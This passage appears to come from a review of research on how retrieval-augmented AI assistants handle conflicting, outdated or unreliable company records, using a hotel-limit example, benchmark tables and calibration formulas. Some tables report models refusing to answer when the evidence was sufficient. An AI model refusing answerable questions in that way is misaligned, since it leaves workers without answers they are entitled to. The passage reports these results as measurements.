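| Complementary information | They give different answers that can all be true | Combines them, without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | They give answers that can't all be true, and the matter is unsettled | Reports the disagreement and sums up each side neutrally | 115 |
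| Outdated information | They differ because some are older | Gives the current answer, and may mention the old one | 62 |
| Misinformation | At least one is probably false | Ignores it and relies on the sound sources | 5 |

The three hotel records are mainly a case of outdated information. If one page gave the limit for London and another the limit for Leeds, they would be complementary, and a good answer would give both or ask for the city. If two departments disagreed about whether a new booking system saves money, that would be a real difference of opinion, and an assistant that reported only one view would mislead.

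Cattan and colleagues tested six set-ups of models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With an ordinary prompt, the answers followed the expected behaviour in 59% to 68% of cases. When the prompt included the correct type of conflict, the range rose to 88% to 91%. Another model marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human judges on 89 of 100 sampled answers, so scores near 90% may be about as high as this test can measure.

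In practice, nobody tells the assistant what kind of conflict it faces. The models identified the type correctly in only 53% to 65% of cases. Asking a model to guess the type first and then answer still helped, by 9 percentage points on average. But the gains were uneven, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on show:

| Type | Ordinary prompt | Model guesses the type first | Prompt names the correct type |
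|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

Most of the improvement came on matters of opinion, where the model had been giving only one side or favouring one. For outdated and false documents, which matter most for company records, guessing the type added less than two points, or about one question. Even the correct type added only six points, and knowing that some document is out of date doesn't tell the model which one.

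Guessing first also made the model slightly worse when the documents agreed. In a sample of failures that Cattan and colleagues read, answers to questions with no conflict or with outdated documents often expressed needless uncertainty or listed several possible answers. Telling an assistant to look for conflicts can therefore produce false alarms, and readers who see many of them may start to ignore real warnings.

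### Whether the user hears about the conflict

An assistant can give the right answer without telling the worker that another document contradicts it. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured whether assistants disclose such conflicts. Working at the telecoms company China Mobile, they built 983 test cases from 491 real questions in Chinese companies' logs, in areas such as energy, medicine and law. Of the test cases, 309 contain contradictory passages. In these cases, an answer gets credit only if it says that the sources conflict and describes how.

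Most answers didn't. Among 13 models, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 44.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.9% and GPT-4.1 came last at 18.5%. The judge was again a language model, and its ratings on this measure closely matched those of human experts. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

All 13 models reported conflicts more often when a case came with explicit rules for handling evidence, such as an instruction to present both sides and cite them. Only about a third of the cases had such rules. Miao and colleagues didn't assign the rules at random, so the cases may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that many models scored low because they weren't told to report conflicts, rather than because they couldn't detect them. An instruction is also much easier to add than a new decoding method.

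The test doesn't measure false alarms, because all 309 cases contain a real contradiction. An assistant that claimed a conflict in every answer and described one wherever it existed would get full marks. The rule also penalises some good answers. In one of the judge's worked examples, an internal memo sets a conference for 28 October, and a notice on the company's website says it has moved to 29 October. Anyone who reads both knows that the date is the 29th, but an answer that gave only that date would score zero for leaving out the memo.

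The benchmarks therefore reward different behaviour. Applied to three possible answers to the hotel question, their marking rules would give roughly these results:

| Answer | DRQA | CONFLICTS | EnterpriseRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The limit is 180." | right | good | no credit |
| "The documents disagree. The 2026 policy says 180 and the 2023 policy says 150." | wrong | poor | credit |
| "The limit is 180 under the 2026 policy, which replaced the 2023 limit of 150." | right | good | unclear |

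The third answer is the most useful to the worker because it gives a number to act on and explains the 150 that the worker may remember or find in an old email. On DRQA or CONFLICTS, it would score no higher than the bare "180". On EnterpriseRAG, the result would depend on whether the judge treats "replaced" as reporting a conflict. Before a company picks a model by its score on one of these tests, it should check that the test rewards the kind of answer the company wants.

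### Conflicts the tests leave out

Most of the company documents in these tests are artificial, because real ones are confidential. Language models wrote DRQA's false and outdated documents, Sun and colleagues' entire collection, and all but 27 of the contradictions in EnterpriseRAG. Miao and colleagues found that assistants reported 36% of the natural conflicts and 32% of the planted ones. The similar rates are some reassurance, but 27 natural conflicts are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Planted contradictions also tend to be simple, with two passages giving different values for the same thing and often nothing else relevant in the collection.

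Some conflicts in company records don't clearly fit any of Cattan and colleagues' five types. The police department whose manual requires both a two-hour and a four-hour refresher course has two rules in force at once, and neither is outdated or an opinion. Cattan and colleagues' annotators never needed an "other" category, but they were sorting web searches, not policy manuals. A good assistant would report both rules and suggest whom to ask, but a benchmark with one right answer per question can't give credit for that response.

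Li and colleagues list further conflicts that DRQA omits. Two figures may differ because one covers a region and the other the whole company. Two teams may describe the same data as an improvement and a decline. Sources may also differ in authority, as when a draft slide deck disagrees with a report that the finance department has approved. This last kind of conflict is common in companies, where a recent chat message can contradict an older policy. A model that has learned only to prefer the newest document would choose the chat message even if its sender was unsure.

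## Whether models favour reliable sources

To weigh a chat message against a policy, a model has to consider who wrote each record. Researchers test whether models do this by keeping a claim the same and changing its source or wording. They find that most models can identify the more reliable of two sources, but many give reliability little weight when they answer.

### Official sources and repeated claims

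Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 models two tables about an invented person, building or organisation. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth. Each model chose between the two values, first with no sources named and then with a source named for each table. They measured how far naming the sources changed the probability of an answer. If a model gave one value a 50% chance before and 65% after, the effect was 15 percentage points.

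All 13 models favoured a value with a named source over one labelled "No source available", and 11 ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The second result is mildly encouraging for company assistants because it resembles ranking a policy above a chat message, but the study used no company documents.

The preference was easy to overturn. When two social media users gave the same value in separate tables, all 13 models favoured it over the government's, an average shift of 34 points. When one user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30 points. But when the table appeared once with both users' names above it, the shift was 6 points and the models still favoured the government's value. So the models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. A search for the hotel limit could easily return 150 several times,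 from the old policy, an expense guide and a few emails.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking. Further training worked better. In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, training combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7. Removing duplicates before they reach the model would be simpler, but Schuster and colleagues warn against doing this without considering the source. Software that kept one copy at random might delete the policy and keep the chat message.

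The models also rarely declined to choose. Given the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 assigned it a probability below 10%, even when no sources were named and nothing favoured either value. These are older models, and they had to answer without reasoning first, so current assistants may do better.

### How a source presents its claim

Most company records don't have a label as clear as "government agency". *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) uses a setting closer to office life, a chat thread in which four sources give estimates and someone asks the assistant for its own. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know what share of customers a start-up keeps. An analyst says 75%, while a partner at the firm, a bank and a customer give figures between 45% and 48%.

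They measured the analyst's influence with the *Source Preference Index*. If $a$ is the analyst's figure, $c$ the average of the other sources and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer, then

$$\text{SPI}=\frac{\hat{y}-c}{a-c}.$$

Suppose the other sources average 100, one source gives 140 and the model answers 130. The index is $(130-100)/(140-100)=0.75$, so the model's answer is three quarters of the way from the average to the lone source's figure. The index would be 0 for an answer of 100 and 1 for an answer of 140.

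The analyst either gave the figure without support or said it came from 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts and gave a margin of error. When nobody agreed with the analyst, the added detail raised the index by 0.445 on average across six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Disclosing a source's conflict of interest changed the index by 0.018, and signs of the partner's seniority changed it by 0.000. With a gap of 40 between the two positions, as in the example above, the added detail would move the answer by about 18 and the disclosure by less than 1.

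This comparison is not quite fair, because a model can reasonably give more weight to an estimate based on 2,400 accounts. The disclosures were also indirect, such as a remark that the bank's figure came from the "same analyst who priced their B round". The experiment shows that hints like this have little effect, but a plain statement that the bank stood to gain might have had more.

It is harder to say whether presentation matters more than agreement among sources. The effect of presentation fell to almost nothing when most sources supported the analyst, but the gap $a-c$ also shrinks as the other sources move towards 140, which leaves less room for presentation to change the answer. Pradhan and Goley therefore compare presentations only at the same level of agreement. They do show that presentation matters most when no other source supports a claim, which is also when the claim most needs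 checking.

The models usually did not check whether the analyst's statistics were possible. In some threads, the analyst gave a margin of error from 74.97% to 75.03%, which is impossible with 2,400 accounts; the correct range is about 73.3% to 76.7%. When asked to review this claim by itself, every model identified the fault at least 95% of the time. In the thread, the five models with visible reasoning questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases, and even when they did, they still relied on the analyst about half the time or more. Across all three scenarios, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

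Technical-sounding jargon that didn't fit the task had very little effect on the models. Instructions had mixed results. A checklist naming the exact faults to look for lowered Claude Opus 4.5's index from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics, but also from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems too strong, because Opus's index fell more for the impossible statistics. So did GPT-5.4's, which fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones. But the same checklist made two smaller models trust both kinds of statistics more. A company would also have to know in advance which faults to list.

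### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

A source's past accuracy is a more direct sign of reliability than its style. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested models with two sources that disagreed about a fact. One had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which answer it supported. Then they swapped the records and asked again. The table gives results for seven of the 13 models. The last three columns show how many percentage points each model's choices moved, in either direction, after each change.

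| Model | Identified the better record | Records swapped | Timing of events changed | Order of text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | 8.2 |

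All seven could tell which source had the better record. GPT-6 Sol always followed it, and Qwen3.8-27B's choices didn't change at all.

The benchmark sets no correct answer for these choices, but a simple calculation suggests one. Suppose only two answers are possible, both are equally likely beforehand, and the records reflect how often each source is right. The odds in favour of the better source are then

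$$\frac{7/8\times 1/2}{1/8\times 1/2}=7,$$

or 7 to 1. A source that is right half the time tells the reader nothing, so the model should follow the other one. On this reasoning GPT-6 Sol's complete reversal is right, and a model that doesn't respond is throwing away useful information. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the question, all seven models were right at least 96% of the time. The differences matter when nobody has marked which record is authoritative.

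The presentation of evidence in the input can change this behaviour. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the sources' records and other relevant facts in plain prose raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26. Arranging the same facts in a structured list added nothing, but adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64 points. Qwen3.6-27B ended at 65 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point throughout, so a company would need to test such a rule on the model it uses. These results suggest that an assistant should receive each document's status next to its text, with an instruction on how to use it.

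Repetition also mattered less here than in the experiment with government agencies and social media users. Repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, while giving the second speaker a separate observation moved them by 59. This model is newer, and the scenarios stated where each report came from, so either difference could explain the result. Company emails seldom state where their information came from, for example that a hotel limit was copied from the 2023 policy.

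### When the only source is a poor one

The worker's search might find the chat message and miss both policies. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested a similar case in *The SMeL Test*. They generated documents in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and rambling unattributed texts, and told models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often the unattributed texts caused a failure. The second and third columns average the results for three better sources.

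| Model | Repeated it when it was the only source | Answered wrongly when a better source contradicted it | Used it in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 14% | 28% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 4% | 28% |
| o3 | 100% | 11% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 5% | 9% |

Models did far better when they had a good source to compare with the bad one. Without one, three of the four almost always repeated the bad source's claims, even though they could answer "I don't know". In one summary, Gemini included a grant programme from a fan fiction story, even though its reasoning had already identified the story as not a factual source.

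These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be more careful, as they were with superseded policies in Shams's test. But a confidently worded chat message may show fewer signs of being unreliable than a superseded policy does.

### Ranking documents by type of source

Since models use source information unevenly, a company can build some of it into the search. Source-aware reranking multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a *prior*, a number set in advance for that type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested this on 120 health documents in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their priors ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text, with blogs at 0.50.

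For the hotel question, suppose policies get a prior of 1.0 and chat messages 0.4. The last two columns also halve the score of any document marked as replaced.

| Record | Similarity | Source prior | Score | Status factor | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 policy | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Chat message | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 2026 policy | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.78 |

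The source prior demotes the chat message, but it leaves the 2023 policy first because both policies are the same type of source. The status factor puts the 2026 policy first, but only if somebody has recorded that it replaced the old one. A factor based on age would also work here, but it would demote old rules that are still in force, like many of the VHA's.

In the health test, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of deliberately misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions. Most of the improvement therefore didn't come from removing misleading documents. The relevant documents in this collection probably happened to come from highly rated types of source, so the gain might be smaller in another collection.

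The test is too small to support firm conclusions, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose the priors by hand. They also point out that anyone who can give a misleading document a trusted label can avoid the penalty. In a company, somebody could do this by accident, for example by saving a draft in the policy folder.

### Keeping track of versions

VersionRAG, a system built by Stuhlmann and colleagues, deals with the problem that source priors leave unsolved. It records which files are versions of the same document and puts them in order, so the software can search only the version a question concerns.

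This filter accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary search. The rest comes from a list of changes that the system prepares in advance. Version 3.13 of a manual may describe a feature that is not in version 3.12 without saying that the feature is new. VersionRAG compares each pair of consecutive versions and stores the differences as separate entries. With GPT-5.4 mini, this raised accuracy on questions about such unstated changes from 59% to 86%. A company assistant could use the same method to tell the worker that the hotel limit rose from 150 to 180 in 2026, even if no policy mentions the increase.

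On all the software questions, the full system scored 94.4% with this model, compared with about 85% for the filter alone. On amended UK laws, it scored between 68% and 75% with four models, compared with 21% to 26% for ordinary search. The gain on laws is good evidence that the approach works beyond software manuals.

Gaps in the archive made answers less precise but not much less accurate. When Stuhlmann and colleagues kept only 26% of the versions, the system could answer 20% of questions with the exact version that introduced a change. It still placed the change between the right two surviving versions 85% of the time.

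Many company records lack the official version numbers or dates that software releases and laws have. The method also assumes that each version replaces the one before it. If the London and Leeds offices each revise their own copy of the travel policy, there is no single latest version. The method can't turn a calendar period into a version either, so it can't handle a question about what changed in the third quarter of 2023.

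### Combining age, source and similarity

SmartVector, which Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposes, combines several signals in one score:

$$\text{score}=0.35\,S+0.25\,T+0.25\,C+0.15\,R$$

$S$ is similarity and $T$ is freshness, which halves every 30 days. $C$ is confidence, which starts at 0.90 for a policy, 0.75 for a wiki page and 0.30 for a chat message. Confidence also halves every 30 days, but use and positive feedback can raise it. $R$ is a small bonus for documents with many links to others.

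The default settings would be a poor choice for the hotel question. If links and feedback are left out, the 2026 policy scores $0.35\times0.78+0.25\times1+0.25\times0.90=0.748$ on the day it comes out, while a chat message posted the same day scores $0.35\times0.80+0.25\times1+0.25\times0.30=0.605$. But the policy's score falls as it ages, and after 16 days it is lower than that of a newly posted chat message. A company that used this formula would need a much longer half-life for policies.

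Xu tested the method on 60 invented topics, such as expense limits, with four versions of each rule. The first three columns of results show how often the top-ranked passage was right.

| Ranking method | Questions about the current rule | Questions about a past date | Current rule, with a wrong chat message present | Superseded passage ranked first for current-rule questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
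| Similarity only | 50.0% | 1.7% | 61.9% | 35.0% |
| Similarity and freshness | 60.0% | 71.7% | 71.4% | 6.7% |
| Similarity and confidence | 58.3% | 5.0% | 66.7% | 13.3% |
| All four signals | 53.3% | 70.0% | 61.9% | 13.3% |

Overall accuracy rose from 31.2% to 61.7%, but almost all of the gain came from questions about past dates. For questions like the worker's, the full method was barely better than similarity alone, and it was no better when a wrong chat message was present. Similarity and freshness together did better in every column. Freshness was a good guide here because each new version replaced the last, which doesn't always happen with real policies.

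The test was small and artificial, and it used a simple word-matching search. It is still a reason to try a plain rule before a complicated score, because adding signals can make the ranking worse if their weights don't suit the collection.

### The objection to silent filtering

Each of these methods can remove a conflict before the model writes its answer. If the software drops the 2023 policy and the chat message, the worker reads "The hotel limit is 180" and never learns that other sources disagreed. That is usually what the worker wants. But the filter may be wrong, and then the worker can't see the evidence of the mistake. For example, if the colleague had heard of a real change to 200, the chat message was the only sign of it.

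Filtering can also hide faults that should be fixed. The police department with two rules on refresher training needs to know that they conflict, and an assistant that always ranks one above the other would let the conflict continue. Schuster and colleagues make the related point that no fixed ranking of sources is right in every context, and that an individual is sometimes more credible than an institution.

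The case for filtering is that outdated passages make models less accurate, and repeated ones can outweigh an official source. Nearly every policy also has an earlier version, so an assistant that reported each one would constantly warn about conflicts the company settled years ago. Some tests also discourage disclosure. Ahdritz and Kleiman marked an answer wrong if it gave both values, even though one source was plainly unreliable.

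As a compromise, SmartVector keeps old versions in the archive and gives the model each passage with its source, date and version, plus a warning if it conflicts with another passage. But Xu measured only which passage ranked first, so it's unknown whether a model would pass the warning on to the user. Miao and colleagues' results suggest that it often wouldn't, since even their best model reported fewer than half of the conflicts in its input. It may be safer for the software to show users the warning directly.

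The right notice depends on why the software set a document aside. If the company has marked the 2023 policy as replaced, a short note that the limit used to be 150 is enough, and often no note is needed. If the software set a document aside only because of its type or age, nobody has resolved the conflict, and the worker should be able to see it. Stuhlmann and colleagues recommend showing the source and version of every retrieved passage. That would let the worker check what the assistant used, but showing what it left out would require a separate record of the filter's decisions.

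## How retrieved text changes a model's confidence

An assistant could help the worker decide what to check by stating how sure it is, for example "150 per night, 95% confident". But the 95% could be its confidence that a document lists a limit of 150, or its confidence that 150 is the actual limit. The document's text shows whether it lists 150, but often gives no evidence that the limit is correct.

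### Two kinds of confidence

Suppose the search finds only the 2023 travel policy. The model can be almost certain that the policy says 150, because it has the sentence in its input. Whether 150 is the limit also depends on whether the policy is still in force:

$$P(\text{limit is }150)\approx P(\text{policy says }150)\times P(\text{policy is in force})$$

Suppose the probability that a policy document states a given limit is 0.99, and the probability that the policy is still current is 0.6. The probability that the limit still applies is then about 0.59, ignoring the chance that a newer policy kept the same limit. An assistant that reports 99% confidence in the limit is far too confident, because that figure is accurate only for what the document says.

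*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often answers given with that confidence are correct. When a record is outdated, a model can be well calibrated about what the record says but badly calibrated about what is true. This difference nearly disappears when the records are current and correct, so a company that tests its assistant only on such records won't see it.

Models seem to be getting better at the first kind. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares older and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at judging whether a text supports a claim. Newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made judgements that were more consistent with their stated confidence. This helps with checking whether a citation supports a claim, but not when the cited policy has since been replaced.

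### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE), the weighted average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, typically ten groups, and calculate

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and nine are right, the gap is zero. If a contradictory passage cuts the number of right answers to six while the stated confidence stays at 90%, the gap is $|0.6-0.9|=0.30$.

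An average over all questions can hide overconfidence on those with bad records. Suppose the model always states 90% confidence, and only a tenth of a company's questions involve contradictory records. If the model is right 60% of the time on those and 90% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is 87% and its ECE is just 0.03. A company would therefore need to measure calibration separately on questions with bad records.

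ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence helps to pick out the wrong answers. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but the worker learns nothing about which answers to check. Researchers therefore often report the *AUROC* as well, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For a worker with limited time to check answers, the AUROC is probably more important than ECE.

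### Passages that don't contain the answer

*Abstention* means declining to answer all or part of a question because the evidence is inadequate. Retrieved text can make models abstain less. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 19%.

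Some of this fall is welcome, because the documents often supplied the answer. But on 52 questions whose passages human labelers judged insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40% wrongly and GPT-4o 15%.

The most quoted result from this research is that Google's Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*). Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, was the weakest of the main models in the study. The two figures also don't seem directly comparable, because the first appears to cover all the questions and the second only those with insufficient passages, which may be harder.

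Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even a wrong one. Software can therefore apply the test without knowing the right answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples. But the 2023 policy, retrieved alone, also counts as sufficient context for the hotel question.

The models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, so always abstaining in those cases would lose many correct answers. The researchers combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to answer. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. The benefit may differ for company questions, since a model is unlikely to have learned a company's private hotel limit in training.

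Newer research suggests that simply telling a model to abstain doesn't solve the problem. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They gave each model 300 questions with enough evidence and 300 without. The table shows six of the 12 models.

| Model | Answered without enough evidence | Refused despite enough evidence |
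|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |

Even the best model answered 40% of the questions it should have refused. Larger models weren't consistently better. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen refused more often than the 32-billion one, including on questions it should have answered. The largest model tested is small by current standards, so leading models may do much better.

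The insufficient evidence in this test was usually close to what the question needed. In one example, the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born. The passages include the director's name and mention an award, but give no birth date. A company search might similarly find that the overseas hotel limit is one and a half times the domestic limit, without finding the domestic limit.

Chen and colleagues also built a small program, RINSE, that scores the evidence before the model writes anything. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether the passages together are sufficient. It ranked a sufficient set of passages above an insufficient counterpart 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading commercial model asked directly. RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds per question, so such a check adds little delay.

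Other systems also check the evidence in stages. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, first estimate whether the search found supporting facts and then whether the answer is consistent with them. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system Google now offers companies, which searches repeatedly for sufficient context before it answers. These checks should catch a page that never mentions the hotel limit, but the 2023 policy would probably pass all of them.

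### Irrelevant, related and contradictory passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured how different kinds of passage affect stated confidence. They asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. With passages that ordinary search engines retrieved from Wikipedia, every model's average expected calibration error (ECE) was above 0.4.

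To find out why, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two extra passages of the same kind, written by a language model. The table shows the changes relative to the right passage alone. The last two columns treat their reported percentages as percentage points, which fits most of their other figures.

| Two added passages | Stated confidence | ECE | Fall in AUROC, Llama and DeepSeek models |
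|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | rose | rose moderately | 0.09 and 0.16 |
| Related, but without the answer | rose | rose | 0.05 and 0.11 |
| Contradictory | stayed about the same | rose by 0.32 and 0.35 | 0.09 and 0.16 |

When the passages contradicted each other, two of the three supported a wrong answer, so some mistakes are understandable. But a model's confidence should fall when it detects a disagreement, and these models' confidence didn't. The rise in ECE is close to that in the worked example above, where accuracy falls and confidence stays the same.

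More surprisingly, irrelevant text made the models more confident. A search tool returns its top few passages whether or not they are useful, so an assistant almost always has some text that could have this effect. If newer models behave the same way, a company could improve calibration by sending the model fewer passages.

### How NOVA trains a model

NOVA is also the name of the training method that Liu and colleagues propose. It starts from three rules for how a model should treat what it retrieves:

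- **Conflict:** if passages contradict each other, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given with no passages.
- **Noise:** adding irrelevant passages should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
- **No useful passage:** the model should rely on what it learned in training.

The model then learns from its own best responses, in four steps:

1. The researchers take questions with known answers and build sets of three passages. Some sets contain a contradiction, some mix the right passage with unhelpful ones, and some contain no useful passage.
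2. The model writes several responses to each question. In each one it judges every passage, judges whether the set points consistently to one answer, and then gives an answer and a confidence.
3. Software discards responses that misjudge the passages or don't apply the rules. From the rest it keeps the one with the lowest Brier score, $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% scores 0.01, and a wrong one at 90% scores 0.81.
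4. The researchers balance the three kinds of set and train the model further on about 2,000 of these responses.

The averages below, over four models and four question sets, compare NOVA with simpler methods. A lower ECE and a higher AUROC are better.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an answer and a confidence | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Put the rules in the prompt | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Train on answers and confidence, without the judgements | 0.41 | 0.65 |
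| NOVA | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Putting the rules in the prompt reduced ECE by about half as much as NOVA did, but AUROC fell slightly. So the instruction brought stated confidence closer to accuracy on average without helping to identify the wrong answers. Training on the answers and confidence alone barely helped, which suggests that the judgements about the passages are an important part of the method.

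An ECE of 0.30 is still poor. Liu and colleagues cite 0.25 as the point above which calibration is unsatisfactory. They got lower figures in some other tests, such as 0.20 when they gave the models five passages instead of three. The method aims to correct confidence, so a model may become less sure of a wrong answer without finding the right one.

The conflict rule is a poor fit for company records. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't reliably tell which of two contradictory passages is true, so it should fall back on its training. That may be sensible for general knowledge, but a model has probably never seen the hotel limit in training, and the passages may well show that one policy is from 2023 and the other from 2026. Under this rule the model would ignore the dates and report low confidence, although the evidence for a limit of 180 is good.

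### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

A wrong passage is harder to deal with when nothing contradicts it. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on the same questions with different passages. In the missing condition, none of the five passages contained the answer. In the misleading condition, software had replaced the right answer in one passage with a wrong one. For instance, one altered passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn as the singer of a song.

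The next table shows how often the models answered when they should have abstained, and how often they answered when the evidence was good.

| Method | Answered with misleading evidence | Answered with good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Told to abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
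| Answer compared with the model's answer without documents | 13.3% | 33.4% |

The simple instruction worked almost perfectly when the evidence was missing, with the models answering 1% of questions or fewer. When the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The instruction has the models check whether they have enough information, and a misleading passage appears to provide it.

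The models are not to blame for all of this, because their instructions also said to use only the passages provided, and often nothing in those passages showed that the answer was wrong. A careful human reader with the same instructions might well name Anne Archer. The experiment mainly shows that an instruction about sufficiency doesn't enable a model to detect a false document. An assistant that has found only an unmarked 2023 policy has the same problem.

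Checking the answer from the documents against the answer the model gives without them reduced errors, but it also discarded about half of the model's correct answers. The check would probably do little for company facts, because it accepts the answer from the documents whenever the model has no confident answer of its own. For example, one model abstained on 95% of a set of questions when it had no documents, and the check lowered the share of misleading questions it answered only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

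The models Setiawan tested reliably abstained when evidence was missing, but most of those Chen and colleagues tested did not. This is probably because Setiawan removed every passage containing the answer, while Chen and colleagues often removed only one of several needed facts or wrote a question to fit the passage closely. The prompts also differed. Models seem less likely to abstain when the evidence is nearly complete than when it is plainly missing.

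Workers also ask questions with several parts, and the records may cover only some of them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this in a small pilot in November 2026. Each question had three parts, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the applicant needs and whether an average of 70% is enough. The reference material covered one, two or all three parts. Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 30 cases five times each.

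With no instruction to stay within the material, Haiku made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama about 90%. A one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and say which parts it didn't cover cut this to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which then failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover. The improvement was large, but the gaps in this test were unusually clear because the three parts rested on separate facts.

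The remaining errors were harder to see. The models tended to make the material sound more definite than it was, turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". It is unclear how common this was because the rate depended on which model marked the answers. Haiku found an unsupported addition in 2% of its own answers to covered parts, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 17% of them. Mohammadi marked some of the answers by hand and also found these cases difficult.

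### Evidence from leading models

Much of this evidence comes from small models, which can be poor at stating confidence even without documents. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. That may help explain why confidence hardly moved when Liu and colleagues added contradictory passages, but it can't fully explain it, since irrelevant passages did raise confidence.

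Larger models usually give more reliable confidence figures, but a newer model is not always better than an older one. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a Brier score of 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367, where lower is better. On the usual form of this score, stating 50% confidence for every answer would earn 0.25. Flash-Lite also did worse than models from the previous generation. A company that switches to a newer but cheaper model could therefore get less reliable confidence figures.

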